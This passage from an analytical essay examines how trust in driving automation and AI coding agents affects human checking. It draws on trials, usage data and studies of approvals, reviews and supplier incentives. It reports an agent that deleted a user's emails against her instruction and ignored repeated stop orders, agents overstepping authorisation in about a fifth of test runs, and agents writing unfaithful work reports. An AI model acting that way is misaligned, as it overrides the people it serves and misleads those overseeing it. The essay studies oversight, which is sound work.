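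None of these figures come from following the same owners from year to year, so they show little about how use changes over the course of ownership. The closest evidence is GM's renewal rate for Super Cruise. After three prepaid years, 30% to 40% of owners pay to keep it. The rest may find it too expensive or may not miss it. Either way, owners do not usually delegate steadily more driving to the system.

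### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have run trials that follow the same drivers over time. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 volunteers from the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars and used the system as they liked.

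Analysts then watched the video from motorways and similar roads and counted drivers as distracted if they were handling a phone, using the car's controls or screen, eating, grooming themselves, reaching for something or reading. This measures what drivers did with their hands, and only indirectly whether they were watching the road. It would therefore count a driver who held a phone while looking ahead as distracted, but miss one who was staring ahead and daydreaming.

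Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups, A, B and C, according to the version they used. The researchers recruited group C, unlike the other two, by weekly motorway mileage, and its training put more emphasis on the system's benefits.

| Group and half of the month | Total hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted when driving manually |
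|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers), first half | 1.6 | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| A, second half | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers), first half | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| B, second half | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers), first half | 18.0 | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| C, second half | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month, their distraction while using it more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout.

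The results for groups A and B rest on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half, so its 24.7% distraction rate amounts to about nine minutes across ten people. Group A's distraction also rose during manual driving, by 4.7 percentage points, about a third of its rise with Pilot Assist. Trust in Pilot Assist can't explain the rise during manual driving, which may have happened because the drivers were getting used to a borrowed car.

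An earlier announcement, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), reported that ten S90 drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the video, and the corrected figures are higher, at more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. These are probably the same ten drivers as group A, so the two results should not count as separate evidence. The 17-fold increase also started from a very low level. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of its time with Pilot Assist in the first half and 6.2% in the second, while group B almost never took both hands off.

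In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C was distracted so soon because its members drove a lot on the kind of road where the system works well. The hours in the table fit this explanation. In the first two weeks, group C's drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each on the roads studied, while group A's drivers averaged 16 minutes each over the whole month. If attention falls as hours of use add up, group C may have gone through the same change within days, too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to detect.

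But group C's drivers may also be people who are more easily distracted, or their training may have made them too confident. They held a phone for 9% of their driving time, compared with 2% or less in the other groups, although they spent only 0.5% of the time manipulating one. The trial had nine drivers and the groups differed in many ways, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Learning what the car will accept

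IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a similar trial with Tesla's Autopilot. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, followed by louder and brighter alarms. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed the car to a stop and stayed off for the rest of the trip.

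The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated into alarms fell by 64%.

The video suggests that the drivers became less attentive, although the number of alarms alone could give the opposite impression. During the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel or did something else. They had learned that a quick nudge of the wheel was enough for the sensor, and they let go again sooner after each reminder.

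The 64% fall is a rough figure because there were only 72 escalations in the whole month. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended with Autopilot shutting the driver out. The researchers also measured attention only around the warnings, so the study doesn't show how attentive the drivers were the rest of the time.

The trial nevertheless gives reason to doubt some of Tesla's evidence on attention. Tesla reports in its dossier that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver, which it takes as a sign of "high driver attentiveness". But drivers may get few warnings because they are watching the road or because they know what the monitoring system will accept, though the current system also uses a camera inside the car, which may be harder to fool than a sensor in the wheel. Tesla also reports that drivers looked at a mirror,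 window or screen before more than 90% of lane changes in Europe, but those drivers were in its engineering cars and may be far more careful than customers.

### Why drivers switch the system off

Drivers also take back control, which gives them a chance to correct their trust. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD. Many had switched the system off because of something it did, such as braking hard for no reason, steering jerkily, running a red light or moving towards traffic in the next lane. Others took over before anything went wrong, for example in bad weather or on a road they didn't know.

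Some of the drivers' reasons for taking over had little to do with reliability. They took over because a passenger was uncomfortable, because they were embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of other drivers, because the trip was short or because they enjoyed driving. When new software came out, some drivers used the system more for a while to test its limits, and others stopped using it until Tesla fixed the bugs.

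Drivers notice mistakes such as sudden braking on an empty road even while looking at a phone. A system that makes many such mistakes may keep its driver more alert than one that makes a few that are hard to notice.

The interviews can't show how strongly such mistakes correct users' trust. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited from online communities of Tesla users, and 91% of the interviewees were men. The study lists reasons for switching the system off but doesn't measure whether people trusted it less, or watched it more closely, the next day. A driver who takes over for one awkward turn may just be making good use of a system with known limits.

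How a system responds to the driver's steering may also affect how willing people are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while GM's and Tesla's stop centring the car. Users of the systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Each pair includes one system that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers, and the survey relied on self-reports.

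### Did trust do the work?

The trials provide the most evidence on the loop's second link, from delegation to less checking. By the second half of the month, people in every group were more distracted with Pilot Assist than they were without it, though only slightly in group A. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports that, in another survey, regular users of three systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on.

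Even this evidence leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they may do so on quiet stretches where they would have turned to other activities anyway. They may also switch it on because they want to answer a message. In both cases, the comparison with manual driving would exaggerate how much the automation distracts people.

The first link, from trust to delegation, gets little support. Across all 29 Volvo drivers, Pilot Assist's share of driving time on the roads studied fell from 28% in the first half of the month to 16% in the second. Those totals depend heavily on group C, which did most of the driving with Pilot Assist. After allowing for differences between the groups, Reagan and colleagues found that the odds of using either Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control fell by 10%. So drivers in groups A and B checked less even as they used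 the system less. The link could still exist, because a driver can use the system on fewer trips but hand over more of the work on each.

No one tested the third link, from unnoticed errors to higher trust. A test would need to record how often the system made mistakes, how many the driver noticed, and how the driver's trust changed afterwards. The Volvo drivers filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to technology before and after the month, but the main analysis compared only their behaviour. IIHS wrote in 2020 that drivers fidget more "as they develop trust", but the trial had not tested that explanation.

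Boredom is another explanation. Supervising a car that steers itself is dull, and a bored driver may pick up a phone despite knowing that this is risky. Boredom fits group C, which was distracted from the start, better than groups A and B, unless the novelty of the system kept those two groups interested at first. Their gradual change could also be explained by habit, in the form of learned carelessness. The Tesla drivers were also learning how to time a nudge.

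Researchers could distinguish trust overshoot from boredom and habit by asking drivers every week how often they expect to have to step in, then comparing the answers with recordings of how often they needed to. If drivers looked away more while their expectations stayed accurate, boredom or habit would be the more likely cause.

Both trials used systems that required hands on the wheel, in cars from 2017 and 2020. The results may not apply to hands-free systems or to FSD on city streets. A newer system that makes fewer mistakes gives drivers less reason to watch, but junctions and pedestrians may hold their attention better than an empty motorway.

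### Does it prevent crashes or cause them?

More distraction doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, because the automation may prevent some that even an attentive driver would have had. The best independent evidence shows no clear effect of partial automation on crashes. Insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, according to Work Truck. IIHS reports that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars added no safety benefit beyond that of such features, and its president compares it to a convenience feature like heated seats.

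Partial automation could still affect safety while it is on. Suppose drivers use it for 7% of their miles, and it halves their crash rate during those miles. Their total crashes would fall by only 3.5%, which would be hard to detect by comparing cars with and without the system. A 3.5% increase would be equally hard to detect. The Nissan and BMW systems are also several years old.

Investigations of individual crashes can show how the combination of driver and system fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. Because such investigations don't cover the trips on which the system braked in time, they can't show whether it causes more deaths than it prevents.

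### The dispute over Tesla's crash rates

Tesla says that FSD makes driving far safer, and its executives have spoken of a car "10x safer" than one with a human driver. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which Edward Markey and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal asked the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, to examine such claims. Drawing largely on an investigation by Reuters, they object to four of Tesla's choices:

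- **Different kinds of crash.** Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, and compared them with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. The national count includes many milder crashes.
- **Older cars.** It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- **A short window.** It counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds.
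- **Missing data.** A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

The first objection could matter a lot. Suppose that Teslas and other cars are equally safe, and that each have 10 crashes that require towing per 10 million miles, 4 of which set off an airbag. Comparing Tesla's 4 with the other cars' 10 would make Teslas look 60% safer. As the senators point out, Tesla could have used a national count of crashes that set off an airbag.

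The time limit could bias the figures in either direction. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, a five-second limit leaves out a crash that FSD helped to cause. But a 30-second limit may count a crash in which the driver switched FSD off normally at a motorway exit and then hit someone through her own mistake. Publishing the figures for both limits would show how much the choice of limit changes them.

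Tesla makes a fairer comparison in its European dossier, between cars using FSD and manually driven Teslas with modern safety features on the same type of road. By its figures, cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road.

Separating the types of road matters because 63% of FSD miles are on motorways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If crashes were three times as common per mile on other roads, and FSD made no difference to safety, its overall crash rate would still be about 17% lower than that of manual driving.

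According to the dossier, the comparison doesn't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and it can't establish cause. This is a serious weakness, given why drivers say they switch the system off. If they take over in heavy rain or at roadworks, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving, and FSD could have a lower crash rate than manual driving even if it prevented no crashes.

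Outsiders can't calculate a better figure from official data. IIHS (2026) notes that NHTSA's crash-reporting order is the only national requirement of its kind for cars with these systems. The order doesn't require carmakers to report how many miles people drive using the systems, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without that mileage. The senators want NHTSA to collect it, along with road type and driving conditions. They also complain that Tesla routinely redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information.

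The objections give good reason to doubt the size of Tesla's advertised advantage, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than driving by hand. A reliable crash rate would help settle whether it is, though it wouldn't show whether drivers pay enough attention. Suppose a system goes from 10 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles to 2, while the share that drivers catch in time falls from 95% to 80%. Crashes would fall by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 per 100,000 miles. If drivers had kept watching as closely as before, crashes would have fallen by four-fifths, to 0.1.

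## What data from AI agents show

Anthropic can count how often Claude Code's users approve, reject or interrupt its actions, and how long they let it work. These records cover far more people than the driving trials did, but they show less about trust because they rarely include which actions were wrong or how reliable users believed the agent to be.

### How users change with experience

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions it was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

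The longest turns grew too. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it later fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The number of users was growing fast, so cautious beginners may have held the median down while established users' turns got longer.

These figures may mean that experienced users oversee the agent less, as the loop predicts, since they approve fewer of its actions one by one. They may instead mean that these users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours the second reading because interruptions increased along with auto-approval. If Anthropic is right, these users delegated more without checking less, and the loop's second link did not hold for them.

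The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence that experienced users are watching the agent, because a user who approves actions one at a time can also stop it by rejecting a prompt. If a turn contains three prompts and the user rejects 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported later in 2026, about 9% of turns include a rejection. Beginners also interrupt 5% of turns, so they would step in on up to 14% in total, compared with 9% for experienced users who see no prompts.

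Anthropic notes that experienced users may also give the agent harder work. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns and 30% of an expert's, and every interruption catches an error, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns catches half of the errors, while an expert who interrupts 9% catches 30%. Many interruptions have little to do with errors, however. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone.

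Users who watch an agent also need accurate information about what it is doing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers often oversee agents afterwards, by reading summaries of what the agent changed and checked. If a summary wrongly lists the tests as passed, even a careful reader may miss the error.

The rise in auto-approval could also have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default during the study, and some users may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start but taken a while to change the setting. The most experienced users also used it unusually often. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate in their first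 week than people who soon stopped using it.

### Do users grant too little autonomy?

Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

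The loop would also produce smooth growth, so the growth doesn't show whether users were correcting for having trusted the model too little or were coming to trust it too much. The internal results are more persuasive because sessions succeeded more often as users intervened less. But a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff may know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

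Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time can be worth using, but its user has good reason to check the result. As Anthropic acknowledges, the five hours are how long a person would need, so they are not comparable with the 45 minutes an agent runs.

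Agents have improved a great deal since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that public models now complete half of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, when the answers can be checked. The length of task they can complete at this rate is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. Users who now leave an agent alone for longer than they did in February may therefore have good reason to do so.

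However, models remain weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. A programmer who learns to trust an agent on code with clear tests may trust it too much when asking it to choose what to build.

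### What approval rates can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of its automated reviewer. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. Users also bypass permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

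People who check commands carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, someone who judges every command perfectly will approve 99%. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired of prompts, also approved 99% of the actions that reached it. To measure how well people check, researchers need to know how many of the approved commands were harmful.

Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they have not simply stopped questioning the agent. The checking rule offers one explanation, since a minute reading a plan can prevent an hour of wasted work, while most single commands are harmless. But users may also reject a plan because seeing it changes their mind about what they want. So we can't infer from the 39% how many commands they would reject if they read them all.

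Bypassing the checks is similarly ambiguous. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted the automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks entirely. Other users may bypass the checks only on isolated machines, as Anthropic advises.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers coded in a mock project and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved it and checked whether the automated reviewer would have blocked it.

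| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped only six more commands than the reviewer alone.

The testers had little reason to care what the commands did, because the project was not theirs and nothing real was at stake. The loss L in the checking rule was therefore close to zero for them. Programmers protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6%. Even so, most of these professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command when they knew that someone was evaluating them, so showing people a prompt evidently does not make them read it.

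Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to support making the automated reviewer the default. The reviewer did better in the comparison partly because the testers checked so little. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the reviewer would arguably be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

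In the earlier tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it does not seem to have reached 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately. Its advantage over inattentive people is so large that a fairer trial would probably still find one, though it might be smaller.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

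This could have happened without any rise in trust. The testers may have been tired, or their attention may have drifted because nearly every prompt was harmless, as in the luggage searches. Testers who clicked without reading would also have got through more prompts, so unless the researchers placed the dangerous command at random, careless testers may have been more common among those who saw it late.

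If trust did rise, 50 harmless prompts were far too few to justify it in a real project. With the earlier figures, a 40-cent check that would prevent a $20,000 loss is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.002%. By the formula Lijo uses, a user would need about 150,000 audited prompts, none of them dangerous, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.002%.

A second trial could separate fatigue from trust by giving some testers a long break after 50 prompts. If they caught as many dangerous commands after the break as at the start, fatigue would be the more likely cause, since a break should not change how much they trust the agent. The researchers could also ask testers before and after the session how many prompts in 1,000 they expected to be dangerous.

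### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

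Unlike the trial, this evidence is realistic, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions include 6 seriously harmful ones, as do 10,000 sessions with the automated reviewer, and the safety systems flag all 12. If they flag 95 manual sessions in total and 250 with the reviewer, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic would need to compare harm per session, or per action, to rule out that the gap comes from flagging more sessions with the reviewer.

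Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each command, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval makes people safer, but it does not show how much harm the automated reviewer prevents.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

Outside researchers can study public software projects, where agents submit their work as pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that becomes part of the project once someone merges it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 in reviewers'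 earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

The reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. The change followed each reviewer's experience more closely than calendar time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same pattern, but it uses the same data, so it adds little independent support.

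Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. They argue that if reviewers were only learning how good the agents were, they would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But under the checking rule, a better agent warrants less inspection. Equally careful reviewers would also leave fewer comments on better code, since they would have less to correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the code had improved.

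*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents in the sample had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written work. People seem to have become more careful with agents' work over time.

Both findings could be true. Yu and colleagues measured how individuals reviewed during the first seven months of 2025, while Agarwal, Miller and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed at all, mostly after that period. More pull requests may now get a review, even as each experienced reviewer puts less effort into reviewing. A project can also require a review of every change, which would raise the review rate without making anyone trust agents less.

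Estimates of how many pull requests people review vary widely:

- Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with one ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor.
- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agents' pull requests received some review, but that other agents did all the reviewing in 58% of those cases. That leaves about 30% of all the pull requests with a recorded human review.
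- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, in which 79.1% showed no sign of a reviewer asking for changes or making them. People visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 by Copilot, but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

Much of the variation comes from what researchers count as a review. Amplifying excludes reviews by the author of the pull request, so it doesn't count a developer's review if she reads the agent's work and submits it under her own name. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' work appears to get more or less independent review than people's work. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests in their data, the only reviewer was the person who had started the agent. A reviewer can also read code carefully without leaving a record, particularly if there is nothing to correct.

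Some reviewers put more work into checking agents' code than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is evidence against the idea that people generally approve agents' work with little scrutiny, though it doesn't show that the reviewers found all the errors.

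### What developers say about their checking

Surveys can cover private work, which data from public projects leave out. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents from several suppliers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They would not learn from the code, for example, that the agent had read a file of passwords.

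Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, as the loop's second link predicts. But this compares different people at one moment, and a developer who is relaxed about risk might do both from the first day. Consistent with this, autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than the rest, so knowing about failures did not seem to make them more careful. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Still, the result suggests that hearing about an error reduces complacency less than seeing one in one's own work, as the students supervising a simulated life-support system did.

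Some developers trust agents because they have no way to check the agents' work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer described shipping a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though this helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

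A developer who reads code in an unfamiliar language may miss an error and believe he has verified the edit, which is worse for his calibration than knowingly leaving it unchecked.

Trust doesn't always grow with use. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports on developers surveyed twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said AI made them more productive, but some people in the second survey still would not stake their reputation on an AI's answer without confirming it elsewhere. Over the same period, the share who said some part of their work experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%.

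### Agents outside coding

Much less is known about agents that do work other than software development. In Anthropic's February study, software development accounted for nearly half of the actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, because an agent's work is harder to check in those fields. But if checking is harder, users may also check less and find fewer errors, so their trust could exceed the agent's reliability by more once they start to delegate.

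The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* recounts a well-known case from the posts of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw, an agent that handles everyday tasks such as sorting messages, had worked well on her test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to".

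Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation. The compressed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison describes screenshots that show her ordering it to stop several times within a few minutes while it carried on. She had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

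Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked on her test inbox for so long (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). This is unusually direct evidence for the loop's first link, since she said that trust built up through use led her to delegate more.

The other links fit the case less well. Yue did not decide to check less, because she told the agent to wait for her approval. By her account, her trust did not come from overlooking errors on the test inbox either. That inbox was too small to cause this kind of failure, so even a perfect record on it was little evidence of how the agent would handle the real one. Her trust may have been well calibrated for the small inbox but far too high for the large one.

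Agents can exceed their instructions without anyone noticing. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a test by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues in which agents carried out 286 tasks from ten areas of everyday life and work, including shopping, travel and healthcare. The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four leading models. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers chose situations likely to make an agent overstep.

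Agents that completed more of the tasks were no less likely to exceed their authority. They also exceeded it slightly more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). A user who judges an agent by whether it finishes the job could therefore see it succeed again and again and never learn how often it exceeded its authority.

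## How suppliers respond to rising trust

Suppliers add a fourth link to the loop by changing their products in response to how people use them. They take heavy use as a sign of trust, so they give the product more autonomy or require less supervision. The new setting becomes the starting point for everyone's habits, including those of users whose trust never rose.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once endorsed this reasoning for individual drivers. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reports that Musk agreed with a Twitter user who wanted drivers with over 10,000 miles of FSD experience to stop getting reminders to hold the wheel. Even without a crash, 10,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. By the formula Lijo uses, it supports 95% confidence only that the driver and car together crash less than once in about 3,300 miles,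 while American drivers average hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes that the police record. The drivers also covered those 10,000 miles with the reminders on, so the miles are even weaker evidence of how safely they would drive without them.

### What the supplier gains and loses

Suppose a supplier can remove a check, such as a permission prompt, from its product. Removing the check saves the average user time worth $300 a month, but it lets through more errors, which cost the user $200 and other people $250. The user traces only $40 of the losses to the product.

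| Whose gain | Monthly gain from removing the check |
|---|---|
| The user's, as the user sees it | $300 − $40 = $260 |
| The user's, in fact | $300 − $200 = $100 |
| The user's and other people's together | $300 − $450 = −$150 |

If the supplier can raise its price by half of what users think they gain, it removes the check and earns another $130 per user. The user is then $30 worse off but believes they are $130 better off. If a court made the supplier pay a third of other people's losses, about $83, removing the check would still be profitable. The supplier would keep the check only if it had to pay more than 52% of those losses.

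Now suppose the product improves until the extra errors cost a tenth as much. Removing the check would then leave the user and other people $255 a month better off in total, and the supplier would earn $148. So a supplier that pays for none of the harm earns about the same whether removing the check is a good idea or a bad one.

How much a supplier gains from autonomy also depends on how it charges. A supplier that bills for computing earns more when an agent runs longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee spends more to serve a heavy user, but that user is probably less likely to cancel.

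Reputation gives suppliers an opposing incentive, but only for errors that people hear about. With the figures used earlier, if an agent's true error rate fell from 5% to 4%, the error rate noticed by a programmer who checks every edit would fall by 0.9 percentage points. For one who checks a fifth of the edits, it would fall by only 0.26 points. As users check less, the supplier therefore gets less credit for making its product more reliable. It has more reason to prevent errors that make the news, such as a fatal crash, than errors that go unnoticed, such as security holes.

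An insurer that handles thousands of claims can spot a risky product that no single customer could identify, and charge more to cover it. But the insurer learns only of losses that lead to claims, and a supplier with liability insurance no longer pays the full cost of its mistakes.

### Why competition may not fix it

A rival that tells customers how many errors they are missing may still fail to win them over. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why, using a model of products with a cost that some buyers overlook, such as the price of ink for a cheap printer. A firm that warns buyers about the ink may not gain their business, because they can then buy the cheap printer and avoid printing much.

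Similarly, a programmer who learns from a rival's advertisement that agents make hidden errors can keep using his current agent and check its work. The comparison with printers is loose, because a printer company profits from selling ink, while an agent's supplier earns nothing from the agent's errors. Still, it suggests that suppliers will advertise the time their products save more than the checking they require.

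The economics of product liability offers a reason to make suppliers pay for the harm their products cause. Spence (1977), in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability*, considers buyers who misjudge how often a product fails. If they judged it correctly, they would pay less for an unreliable product, which would give the supplier a reason to improve it even without liability. Buyers who overestimate reliability don't demand that discount, so trust overshoot strengthens the case for liability. When the victims are bystanders, the case holds even without overshoot, because they had no part in the sale.

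But if the supplier pays for everything, users could have less reason to be careful. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) analyses the case where a failure depends on both the seller's quality and the buyer's care. Many warranties are partial, partly because a full warranty gives the buyer little reason to be careful and the lack of one gives the seller less reason to build well.

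Partial driving automation is similar, since many crashes happen only when the car makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it. However, drivers risk injury, so they have a strong reason to watch the road even if the carmaker pays all the damages, whereas a programmer whose supplier covered every loss would have much less reason to read the code.

### Tesla's messages to drivers

Tesla has strong reasons to encourage drivers to use FSD. According to Transport Topics, Musk has said that autonomous driving will determine whether the company is worth a lot of money or "basically zero". *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the goals in Musk's pay package include 10 million active FSD subscriptions. That is nearly six times the number at the end of September 2026.

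In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable with letting people text and drive, "because that's really what people want to do". On 4 December a user of X asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed it, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg points out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, and that Tesla tells drivers in the Model Y owner's manual not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features.

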